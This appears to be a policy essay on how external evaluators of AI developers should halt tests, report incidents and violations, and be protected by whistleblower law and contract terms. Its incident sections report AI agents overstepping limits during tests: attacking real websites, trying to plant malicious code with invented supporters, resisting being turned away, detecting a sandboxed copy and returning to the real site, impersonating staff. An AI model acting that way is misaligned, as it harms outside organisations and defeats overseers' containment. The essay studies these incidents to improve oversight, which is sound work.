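The objection justifies some kinds of further work much better than others. Preserving evidence is the easiest to defend, because it doesn't give the evaluator access to anything they weren't already entitled to see. The evaluator completes the evidence file and asks the developer to keep the checkpoint. A sudden request to keep a particular checkpoint could alert the developer, so the contract should require the developer to keep every tested checkpoint for a fixed period, perhaps a year.

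Repeating an authorised test is also usually reasonable, as long as the test is safe and the evaluator keeps to the agreed settings and budget. A second set of runs will be useful evidence if the developer or an authority later doubts the score.

Questioning staff carries more risk and is less urgent. Routine technical questions are part of testing, but asking who ordered a change or who knew of a result treats the person answering as a suspect or a witness. An evaluator without a mandate to examine compliance should leave such questions to the developer's board or an authority. If an employee volunteers information, the evaluator can listen and write a dated note, but shouldn't send the employee back to collect more.

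Evaluators should stop investigating intent before anything else. They rarely need to know why a developer released a model without a required safeguard to have reasonable cause to believe that it did. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) includes an example of reporting before such questions are settled. In September, Transluce told the Canadian government about apparent attempts by AI agents to hack a government website, but said it could not confidently link them to OpenAI. The government replied that it had seen no sign of a compromise, and OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings. Transluce could have spent months trying to establish whose agents they were, but the government needed to check its systems regardless of who was responsible.

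If evaluators stop before questions of intent, an authority may never take those questions up, and an employee who would have talked to a familiar evaluator may refuse to talk to a state lawyer. This is a good reason to give some evaluators an explicit mandate to investigate compliance, with training in interviews, but not to let every model tester do so.

### When a test reaches real systems

An evaluator has to end a test immediately if it reaches systems that belong to somebody else, as happened in three sets of incidents in 2026.

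In one faulty test, models attacked a real website that shared its name with Irregular's fictional target. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that models from a few of its customers did this in a handful of runs, mistaking the site for part of the exercise. After working with a customer on the problem, Irregular disabled the evaluation and reviewed all the relevant logs.

The incidents were hard to notice. By Irregular's account, they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. If the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, someone who read 500 randomly chosen transcripts in full would have a probability of only $1-0.9999^{500}$, or about 5%, of finding at least one. Automated filters would flag too much, because nearly everything an agent does in a hacking test looks like an attack. Irregular normally had 48 to 72 hours to complete its evaluations,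 which must have made the incidents harder to notice.

The AI Security Institute had enabled internet access so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. It ran one challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to support the change. The maintainer rejected the change, and the Institute has found no resulting harm.

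AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, and within an hour of the alert staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July, and the alert came from general security monitoring because nobody had built a monitor for the evaluation itself. A rule that evaluators must stop a harmful test is of little use if nobody is monitoring the test. AISI is now introducing monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions as they happen.

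Evaluators also need a way to cut off an agent without its cooperation, because telling it to stop isn't enough. According to the Associated Press, Anthropic's later review found that Mythos 5 was very hard to turn away from the attack once it had begun, even when told that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people.

Trajectory Labs made a different mistake in October by restarting a test too soon. To test whether agents respect restrictions when their task is impossible, the company asked them for the answers to ten problems that didn't exist in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI. Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* reports that the test used 80 agents based on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The agents could visit Epoch's website, and some tried to break into it. Epoch noticed the attempts and allowed the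 test to continue on a local copy of the site, but the agents worked out that it was a copy and returned to the real one.

Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports three events and confirms that the agents impersonated Epoch's staff but accessed no private data. Trajectory Labs acted reasonably in asking Epoch and moving the agents to a copy of the site, but it should not have resumed the test before making sure that they could no longer reach the original. The test was designed to find out whether the agents would look for other routes, and blocking one route at a time left them free to do so.

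*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued on 16 October for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents, recommends verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume work. This includes checking that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms all work, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The agencies also recommend preserving the model's weights and the test environment as far as an investigation requires. The practices are voluntary, but an evaluator could reasonably write them into a contract.

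These incidents suggest that evaluators must halt a test as soon as they have reason to think it has reached, or is about to reach, a person, system or private data that nobody authorised it to reach. They shouldn't wait to learn whether the agent meant any harm or believed it was in a simulation. AISI (2026) was still examining those questions three months later. The Institute continued to investigate with the developers after halting the test, and it could review all 122 runs because it had kept the records.

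### Why evaluators must report their own failures

The people affected may not know that anything happened. SC Media reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity runs and found three cases in which its models had reached real systems through outside test environments. Two of the affected organisations that Anthropic could contact had not noticed until it told them. They could not have changed their passwords or checked for damage without that warning.

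The evaluator should also tell the developer quickly, since the developer may be running the same model elsewhere. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July. AISI discovered its incident on 28 July and told OpenAI on 3 August, according to OpenAI (2026). Six days isn't long to work out what each model did in 122 runs, but a short notice on the first day would have let OpenAI start checking its own systems. OpenAI has since promised to review how its outside testers handle stop conditions and incident notification.

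Other customers may need the same warning. SC Media recommends that contracts require evaluators to notify a customer of any serious fault they find in an environment used for that customer's tests, even if they found it while working for someone else. This would also protect developers, because a damaging score might result from a faulty environment rather than from the model.

Public reports can wait a little longer than these warnings. Irregular published its account only after its customers had made their own disclosures, out of respect for their processes. That seems fair to the customers if the affected organisations had already been told. The report's content is harder to defend. Blaze Media's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) points out that Irregular never gave the total number of real-world attacks, and quotes the computer scientist Alan Woodward's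 complaint about "marketing spin". Irregular says the disclosures refer to one underlying issue, while Anthropic counted three incidents in six runs. Counting by cause helps engineers decide what to fix, but the public also needs the number of organisations attacked. AISI set a better example by reporting 10 runs and 19 actions.

*Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) says that Trajectory Labs openly described a gap in its own oversight when a manager went on medical leave, and that Epoch published its own account the same day. Epoch proposed that evaluators should, at a minimum, obtain informed consent before testing, actively monitor the tests and report fully afterwards. Neely thinks each organisation behaved well because it knew the other would publish. This is plausible, but it implies that the incentive disappears when the affected party never finds out about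 the incident.

The agencies' October advice asks organisations to notify affected parties and the government, and to share information publicly where appropriate. It calls significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise its operator's limits a "control incident". National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* defines a "near-miss" as an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. Irregular's runs are a borderline case, because the models were attacking a name they had been given. An evaluator shouldn't delay a report to settle whether a case qualifies, since the website's owner has the same problem either way.

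Developers have also been slow to disclose incidents. A security executive writing in TechRadar (*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*) says that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach. An evaluator that criticises such a delay will have little credibility if it hid its own. Concealment would also give the developer leverage over the evaluator. A company accused of skipping a test could threaten to reveal the evaluator's secret, or use it to persuade an authority not to trust any of the evaluator's results.

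Evaluators also have an interest in playing down their own failures. AISI planned to have METR review its incident independently, which is a sensible precaution, especially if the same run contains both the evaluator's mistake and evidence against the developer. In that case, the evaluator may be tempted to emphasise the developer's part.

### A decision procedure

An evaluator can take the four acts in order of urgency:

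1. **Check for danger.** If the test has reached someone or something without authorisation, or is about to, halt it along with every other run that shares the fault. Save the logs and the state of the environment, then warn those affected and the developer. Restart only after testing the containment.
2. **Secure the evidence.** Save what the contract allows. If the test is safe and authorised, finish the planned runs under the agreed settings.
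3. **Ask routine questions, then stop.** Ask for the technical information needed to decide whether there is reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke a commitment. Once there is, report it. Go on to ask who knew and why only if the mandate covers compliance.
4. **Decide whether silence is needed.** If the report goes first to an authority, don't mention it to the developer while disclosure could harm the investigation. Warnings about danger are an exception. Ask the authority which work should continue.
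5. **Follow an authority's request to pause.** Ask for it in writing, with the activities it covers and a date for review. If the developer asks for a pause instead, record the request and the reason, and tell whoever received the report.
6. **Decide last whether to leave.** Stay if the work is still useful and honest. Withdraw if the developer has restricted access so much that the evaluator's presence would mislead the public, or if the evaluator can't continue without helping to conceal the breach.

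Evaluators are most likely to struggle with the third step, because a suspicion is interesting and there is always another question to ask. If they write down in advance what would count as reasonable cause, they can more easily notice when they have it.

#### An agent enters a clinic's booking system

A contracted tester sees that an agent has entered a real clinic's booking system because someone misconfigured the test network. The tester ends all the runs on that network and saves the logs. They tell the clinic the same day what the agent did and when, and notify the developer. They use their own logs to work out how far the agent went, without entering the clinic's system again.

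The tester has no suspected violation to report against the developer, since the misconfiguration was the tester's own. If the tester also finds in the logs that a safeguard the developer had promised for this test was missing, the tester should report that separately and say plainly that the network fault happened too. The engagement can continue once the tester has fixed the network and checked that the fix works.

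#### Two days of access remain

An evaluator has planned 60 runs of a hacking test in a closed environment. The model has succeeded in 12 of the first 20 runs, while the developer reported a 35% success rate. The required safeguard is also missing. The evaluator loses access in two days.

Nothing here is dangerous enough to halt the test. The evaluator should finish the 60 runs, save the transcripts and ask the developer how many attempts it allowed per task. If 36 runs succeed and the settings match, the evaluator has reasonable cause and should report without trying to find out who approved the 35%. If only 26 succeed, or 43%, the model may well be below the threshold, and the evaluator will have avoided making an accusation based on only the first 20 runs. In either case, the evaluator can tell the developer the score, because it is an ordinary test result.

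#### The safety officer approved the switch

An embedded assessor whose agreement allows reports to authorities comes across minutes showing that staff replaced a 58% result with 35% and that the safety officer approved the change. The assessor reports this to the state's attorney general, who opens an investigation and asks in writing that nobody approach the staff involved.

The assessor should continue the scheduled review of the developer's monitoring, since leaving suddenly would attract attention. They shouldn't ask anyone about the 58% or search for more messages. If an engineer brings up the subject, the assessor can listen and make a note. If a manager asks whether the assessor has reported the company, the assessor should decline to discuss it and not lie.

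If the agreement also requires a weekly summary of everything the assessor has found, the assessor should take legal advice and ask the attorney general's office what the summary may leave out. If three months pass without news, the assessor should ask whether the request to stay away from the staff still applies.

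## Whether reporting should be a duty, and what protects those who report

The assessor who found the minutes about the 58% result could go to the attorney general because the agreement allowed it. Under a different contract, the same report could have been a breach. Failing to report could also have been an offence if the law had required assessors to come forward.

An evaluator has a duty to report if a law or contract requires them to report in set circumstances and penalises them if they don't. An evaluator has permission to report if they may choose whether to report and are protected if they do. A contractual ban forbids them to share what they have learned, usually through a confidentiality clause covering everything the developer hasn't published.

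Suppose the developer decides whether the evaluator will test its next model. If their contract bans reporting, the developer can threaten to sue. A court might refuse to enforce a clause that hides lawbreaking from the authorities, but the evaluator would learn this only after being sued. If reporting is allowed but optional, the evaluator can report without legal risk, but the developer will know that the evaluator chose to report and may not invite them back. If the law requires reporting, the evaluator can answer a request for silence by pointing out that staying silent would be illegal.

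Ordinary confidentiality clauses make it more important whether evaluators have a duty to report or only permission. Many of these clauses allow disclosures "required by law", which covers an evaluator who has a legal duty to report but not one who is merely permitted to. They often also require the person disclosing to warn the other party first, which could give a developer time to alter its records.

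### What a duty would add

If reporting were a duty, an evaluation firm that judged its evidence strong enough would have to report it. The firm's managers are badly placed to make that choice themselves, because they have to weigh a report against the firm's future access. METR has acknowledged that its relationships with developers influenced some judgement calls in its Hugging Face report. A duty wouldn't remove this pressure altogether, since somebody must still decide whether the evidence is strong enough.

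A duty to report also makes a report look less like disloyalty. An embedded assessor may share an office with the developer's staff for months and depend on their goodwill. If everyone knows from the first day that the assessor must report certain things, the staff have less reason to take a report personally. If the duty applied to all evaluators, a developer also couldn't shop around for one known never to report.

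*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites figures suggesting that whistleblowers expose 40% of the fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. These figures can include only detected fraud. They also support allowing people to report more than they support requiring it, because many of those whistleblowers probably had no legal duty to report anything.

### What happened when banks had to report

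A broad duty to report can produce a great many reports, as British money-laundering law shows. People in regulated businesses face up to five years in prison if they fail to report when they had reasonable grounds for suspicion. A mistaken report made in good faith has almost no consequences for them, and a proper report doesn't breach any duty of confidence. Given these incentives, businesses sent the National Crime Agency about 860,000 reports in the year to March 2023.

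Many of these reports are weak. In 2019, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, examined a sample of reports in which businesses asked for consent to go ahead with a transaction. About 15% did not meet the low legal test of suspicion, and only about half gave reasonable grounds for suspicion.

American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks and wanted lighter reporting rules, had earlier surveyed 19 of them and found that law enforcement followed up on a median of about 4% of their reports. This suggests that banks spend a great deal of effort on reports that nobody examines closely, though investigators may have used more of them, since they can search the database without telling the bank.

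If the fine for failing to report money laundering is high enough, a bank will report everything, including transactions it thinks are probably innocent. The economist Előd Takáts calls this "crying wolf". The authority then learns less from the reports, because it can no longer tell which transactions the bank suspects. Takáts concluded that lower fines, or even charging banks a fee for each report, could make reporting more useful.

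A hypothetical example shows how this could happen with AI. Suppose evaluators come across 200 possible violations in a year, of which 10 are real. Using their own judgement, they report 30, including 9 of the real ones. Under a threat of heavy fines, they report 150, including all 10. The share of reports that are correct falls from 30% to about 7%. Suppose also that the authority has time to examine only 50 reports and can't tell in advance which are correct. If evaluators use their own judgement, it can examine all 30 reports and find 9 violations. If they report under the threat of fines, it can examine only a third of the reports and should expect to find about 3.

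An office with one technical specialist could fall behind after a few dozen reports, even though evaluators work with too few developers to ever send hundreds of thousands. Over-reporting would also harm the evaluations. An evaluator afraid of a fine might report the surprising hacking score immediately instead of asking how many attempts the developer had allowed, and might have lawyers write every message.

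A duty to report doesn't have to produce too many reports. A British bank employee has to report a bare suspicion, but Section 10A requires reports to the SEC only on material matters that a company has failed to resolve, and there are only a handful of these a year. With a duty this narrow, the risk is more that the authority will hear too little.

### Who should have the duty

A reporting duty may also lead fewer developers to admit evaluators. A developer that admits evaluators voluntarily can avoid the duty by admitting none, whereas a listed company can't avoid Section 10A by refusing an audit. The developer could also keep the evaluators but give them less access, for example by replacing staff interviews with written answers from its lawyers. Nobody has measured how large this effect would be. It could be small for a company that has publicly promised embedded assessment and large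 for one that is still deciding whether to allow it.

Reporting should therefore be a duty only where the law requires developers to give evaluators access. Statutory auditors should have this duty, because the developer must hire one and every candidate would be under the same obligation. They should have to report once they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer committed a material breach, and the law should protect good-faith reports that turn out to be wrong. Auditors should be fined for not reporting only if they deliberately ignored clear evidence. If fines apply more broadly, auditors will report everything, as banks do.

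Voluntary evaluators should have the right to report, and no contract should be able to remove it. They can also get some of the benefits of a duty by publishing a reporting policy and applying it at every developer. The policy might commit them to reporting any material suspected violation that the developer has not explained within 30 days. Developers would know this before signing, so a later report would be harder to describe as a betrayal. Evaluators might lose a few invitations because of the policy, but that is better than learning after they find a violation that the developer expected silence.

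### Confidentiality clauses

Permission to report is of little use if people think their contract overrides it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although he risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Few people would take that risk, and those who sign and stay silent get no press coverage.

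Evaluators rarely hold equity in the developer, but a small firm that risks a lawsuit from one of the world's richest companies has a similar reason to keep quiet. A contract clause can deter the firm from reporting even if no court would enforce it.

*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) cites a US securities regulation, SEC Rule 21F-17, which makes it unlawful to impede someone from communicating with the agency, even if no one is deterred. The rule isn't limited to employees, so a developer shouldn't be able to use a testing contract to stop an individual evaluator from telling the SEC about a possible fraud on investors. But it doesn't help someone who wants to tell California's Attorney General about a skipped test.

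Another federal law gives individuals immunity from trade-secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law. This is probably the most useful existing protection for an evaluator in the US, because it covers disclosures to state officials and doesn't depend on who employs the person. But it is written for individuals rather than firms, and it is less certain to defeat a claim for breach of contract.

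An evaluator should therefore negotiate an express exception before the work begins. It should:

- allow reports of a suspected violation of law or of a published safety commitment, in place of the usual "required by law";
- name the kinds of authority that may receive them;
- cover the documents needed to support the report, with safeguards for dangerous material;
- allow confidential advice from a lawyer;
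- require no advance notice to the developer;
- continue after the engagement ends.

A developer could reasonably object to the second half of the first item, since a regulator may have no power to act on a broken promise, and the disclosure would then expose secrets without any benefit. One compromise is to let the evaluator first describe the broken promise to the authority and hand over confidential documents only if the authority says it can act.

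### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects people from punishment for good-faith testing and reporting within set limits. In 2024, Longpre and other researchers proposed that developers offer a legal safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules, and a technical one, which is a promise not to suspend their accounts. Independent researchers need both, because a company can end their research as surely by suspending their accounts as by suing them, and a suspension costs the company nothing.

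Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. This reduces researchers' risk of prosecution, but the companies whose systems they test can still sue them.

A developer's safe harbour has a similar gap. If an evaluator's agent breaks into a clinic's booking system, the developer can't forgive the intrusion on the clinic's behalf. The safe harbour may also cover less than the researcher assumes, because a company that welcomes reports of jailbreaks has not necessarily agreed to let the researcher tell a regulator that its managers ignored those reports.

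Developers could also promise not to sue, withdraw access or refuse renewal because the evaluator made a good-faith report to an authority. The contract should specify a remedy if the developer breaks this promise, such as paying the remaining fees or letting the evaluator complete the planned tests. Otherwise, an evaluator who loses access would have to persuade a court to put a value on tests that never took place.

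### Whom the whistleblower laws cover

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people from their own employers, but external evaluators don't work for the companies they report. Gitau and colleagues identify this gap in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that would create the first federal protections specifically for AI workers. Existing laws have the same gap to varying degrees.

| Law | Evaluation firm | The firm's staff | Individual contractor | Unpaid researcher |
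|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | Probably not | Arguable | No |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Indirectly, if connected to a person who reports | Yes, for what they learn through work | Yes | Volunteers, yes; ordinary users of a product, probably not |
| UK Public Interest Disclosure Act | No | Against their own employer; against the developer only in some arrangements | Only if they count as a "worker" | Generally no |
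| Proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act | No | Not against the developer | Yes | No |

SB 53 protects "covered employees" who report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. California's general whistleblower law covers employees in every industry, so it also helps an evaluation firm's staff. It would probably stop the firm from firing someone who had reported a developer to the state, but the developer could still cut off the firm, which is the more likely response.

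Europe's directive is much broader. It covers people who learn of a breach through work, including the self-employed, volunteers and those working for contractors and suppliers. It also protects organisations connected with the person who reports, and it forbids retaliation such as ending a contract for services early. Someone who breaks a confidentiality agreement isn't liable if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach.

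These protections have applied to reports under the EU AI Act since August 2026. They suit evaluation firms better than any American law does, although a firm in California may find it hard to use remedies that depend on national courts in the EU. A researcher who tests only the public product would also have to show a work-related connection. A university researcher whose job is to study the model has a better argument for this than a hobbyist.

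The UK's 1998 law protects "workers", who include some people whom an outside firm supplies to another business, if they don't largely set their own terms of work. An embedded assessor might qualify for protection against the developer on that basis, but a tester who works through an API almost certainly would not. British law cancels any contract term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. Protected disclosures cover crimes, breaches of legal obligations and certain dangers, so reporting a broken voluntary promise might not qualify.

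#### The federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, had tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block.

The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies. They would need to show only that their report was a contributing factor in the retaliation, and if they succeeded, they could get their job back and twice their lost pay. They could not sign these rights away.

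The bill's protection has a serious gap. It covers reports of federal violations, but a developer that skips a test required by its framework may have broken only state law. The person reporting would then have to show a substantial and specific danger, and that the company failed "to appropriately respond" to it. Gitau and colleagues object that no comparable statute has this second requirement, and that an employer could point to almost any response as a defence. They are right, and the requirement would be especially hard for outside evaluators to meet because they may never learn how the company responded.

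They propose covering anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, and using the word "person" so that organisations qualify too. *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) is a good precedent for looking beyond direct employment. In that case, the Supreme Court held that the whistleblower provisions of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protect people who report fraud at listed companies, also cover employees of those companies' contractors.

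Adding evaluators to the definition wouldn't be enough, because reinstatement and back pay compensate someone who has lost a job. An evaluation firm that is denied the next model needs a quick order restoring access, since the model may be public by the time the case ends. Gitau and colleagues ask for temporary orders while a case continues, though they had employees in mind.

Their proposals would also protect people who go to the public after official channels have failed or when danger is imminent. Ganz and Koch, two of the four authors, advised against public disclosure rights in their own guide that month because such rights have no precedent in the US. The disagreement is probably more about political tactics than principle. For now, an evaluator should assume that publishing confidential evidence in the US carries much more legal risk than giving it to an authority.

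### When reporting is part of the job

An engineer who writes to the attorney general about a colleague's conduct is plainly blowing the whistle, but an evaluator who puts the same facts in a weekly report may only be doing what the contract requires. Lawyers call such required reporting "duty speech", and Ganz and Koch warn that US states do not consistently protect it. A company could argue that a red-teamer who reported a missing safeguard was "merely doing their job".

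Excluding reports made as part of someone's job from whistleblower protection gives the least protection to people whose work is finding problems. The exclusion isn't absurd, because a law that treated every critical test report as whistleblowing would make it hard to dismiss an incompetent tester. In 2001, a federal appeals court held that the law protecting US government whistleblowers did not cover reports made as part of normal duties. Congress changed the law in 2012, but employees whose main job is to investigate wrongdoing still have a heavier burden of proof. California's general whistleblower law is better on this point because it protects employees whether or not disclosure is part of their job.

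A legal duty to report suspected violations could weaken protection for evaluators, because every report the law requires becomes part of their job. Any statute that creates the duty should therefore state that reports made under it have full protection. Until then, an evaluator can put a suspected violation in a separate, dated letter that identifies it as one, instead of leaving it deep in a test report.

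The US securities whistleblower programme normally pays people 10% to 30% of the money collected when their information leads to sanctions above $1 million. Auditors, however, generally can't claim an award for what they learn about a client during an audit that securities law requires. Exceptions include cases where an auditor reasonably believes that a report is needed to prevent substantial harm to investors, or has waited 120 days after raising the matter internally. A separate rule bars an award if reporting to the SEC would be contrary to Section 10A.

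The restriction applies only to the money, so auditors can still report. It makes sense because auditors already have a route to the SEC, and the prospect of a large award might tempt them to bypass the board. AI evaluators should not receive a share of fines either. Developers and courts would have good reason to distrust an evaluator who could get rich by finding a violation.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

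In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals of Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang to 1 October. All three were employees rather than outside evaluators, but the case has become the main public example of what can happen to people who deal with such evaluators.

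The fullest account, by The Wall Street Journal, appears in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that revealed less of the model's reasoning. OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, in chats with Ryan Greenblatt. METR had contracted Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, to help analyse the Hugging Face logs. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI dismissed all three about a week after inspecting the phones.

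#### OpenAI's account

OpenAI says the researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. In its statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it wrote that its investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". It said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that it had never dismissed anyone for doing so.

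OpenAI told NPR that the three researchers had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (carried by KJZZ as *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). It told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason it dismissed them. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that OpenAI alleged a "pattern of misconduct" but published no details.

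#### The researchers' account

The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company and say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Balesni says he had authorisation to talk to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from a proposal before sharing it. The proposal asked developers not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. Greenblatt also denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

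Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it had fired him for how he communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his reply: "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He believes OpenAI fired him for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, and she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company did object to.

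The three fired OpenAI safety researchers wrote in an open letter that they had dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. If that is accurate, some senior people at OpenAI knew about at least some of these dealings.

#### What is established

Nobody disputes that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers after a leak investigation, that Korbak's job included dealing with METR, or that all three had raised safety concerns. The two sides disagree about whether they disclosed anything confidential and whether the company's stated reasons were its real ones. A company can have a genuine security complaint against an employee and also be glad to lose a critic, so evidence for one explanation doesn't rule out the other.

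The policy in force at the time, Balesni's authorisation and the findings of the internal investigation could settle much of this. OpenAI has an ordinary reason not to publish personnel files, but it could give the researchers a written explanation and let them decide whether to release it. The disappearing messages prove little by themselves. Korbak calls them standard security practice, but an investigator can fairly point out that they destroy the record that might have cleared him.

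Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on 29 October. They asked him to explain by 13 November what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked for a promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Their letter called the researchers "apparent whistleblowers", which assumes part of what is in dispute.

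The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI did not openly do so. In November it included METR among the assessors it named, but said only that it intended to go ahead.

#### What the case means for evaluators

The case doesn't show that OpenAI punished an evaluator. METR and Redwood could still publish within the agreed terms, and METR later hired Greenblatt. The case also doesn't show retaliation for reporting a suspected violation, since the public accounts don't mention any report from the three to an authority.

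The dismissals at OpenAI show that protecting evaluators isn't enough if employees are afraid to talk to them. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid of speaking to third parties. He is an interested witness, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. But the fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals, because employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it.

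SB 53 protects employees' disclosures to certain recipients, and METR is not one of them. An engineer who told an embedded assessor about a skipped test might therefore have no protection under the law, although an engineer who told a manager with authority over the matter could be protected. Lawmakers could fix this by treating disclosures to evaluators the developer has let in as internal reports.

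Developers could fix much of this sooner with written rules. Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, quotes the letter's request that OpenAI "set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organizations". The rules should say which subjects staff may discuss, which channels they may use and who can approve exceptions. At least one channel should be confidential from managers, because staff are unlikely to report a manager in a chat room that the manager can read. The evaluator should have a copy of the rules before interviewing anyone.

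### Reducing an evaluator's dependence

Anthropic requires independent evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. It now also uses the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. The independence requirements rule out the most obvious conflicts of interest, but a large consultancy could easily meet them and still hope to win other work from the developer. A nonprofit that takes no money from the developer may still need access to its next model to remain relevant, so money and access need separate remedies.

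#### Pooled funding

Under pooled funding, developers pay into a common fund, and an independent body chooses and pays the evaluators. A developer therefore can't reward a friendly evaluator or stop paying a critical one.

Good evidence for this comes from pollution control. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment with several hundred industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other technicians recheck some of their readings. In the second year, they also paid these auditors partly for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely than the others to report falsely that a plant met a pollution limit, and the plants they audited reduced their emissions.

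The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the pool. A pollution reading is also easier to recheck than a judgement about a safety framework. Even so, the size of the effect is a strong reason to stop developers from choosing and paying their own statutory auditors, which SB 315 now lets them do in Illinois.

A pool for frontier AI would have only a few contributors, so one developer might provide a third of the money and have real influence if payment were voluntary. A compulsory levy based on revenue would solve that. Random assignment would be harder, because few teams have the necessary skills and some have worked closely with one developer. The body running the pool could instead assign each team for a fixed term and exclude teams with a recent conflict of interest.

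#### Guaranteed access after an adverse report

Pooled money wouldn't help evaluators if the developer denied them access. The contract could guarantee access for a set period, such as a year or the next two major models, whatever the evaluator concludes. An evaluator could then report a suspected violation in the first month and still check later whether the developer had fixed the problem.

The developer could formally comply while answering questions slowly or sending junior staff to meetings. The agreement should therefore specify the access in measurable terms, including the systems available, the minimum testing time and the number of days the developer has to answer a request. If answers took two days before the report and three weeks afterwards, the evaluator would have evidence of the delay to show the board.

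A guarantee could also protect a bad evaluator. An evaluator who put users at risk by carelessly handling a working exploit could make a weak accusation and then claim that any removal was retaliation. Developers need a way to remove such a person, but they shouldn't be the only ones who decide whether the removal is justified.

#### Rules against ending the contract

California presumes retaliation when an employer punishes an employee within 90 days of certain protected complaints, unless the employer shows a legitimate reason. Gitau and colleagues want the same presumption in the federal bill. The presumption would also work well in evaluation contracts. A developer that ended an engagement within 90 days of a report would have to prove its reason to an arbitrator, and the evaluation firm would keep its access in the meantime unless there was an urgent security risk. The developer could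 immediately suspend an individual accused of leaking, as long as the firm could send a replacement.

Ninety days may be too short, because a developer could wait until the contract expired and then decline to renew it. Nobody can force a company to renew a voluntary contract forever, and an evaluator who has done poor work has no claim to renewal. Longer fixed terms would reduce the problem, especially if they didn't end on the same dates as major releases. If a developer did not renew after an adverse report, both sides could be free to state their reasons publicly, so that the next evaluator would at least know what had happened.
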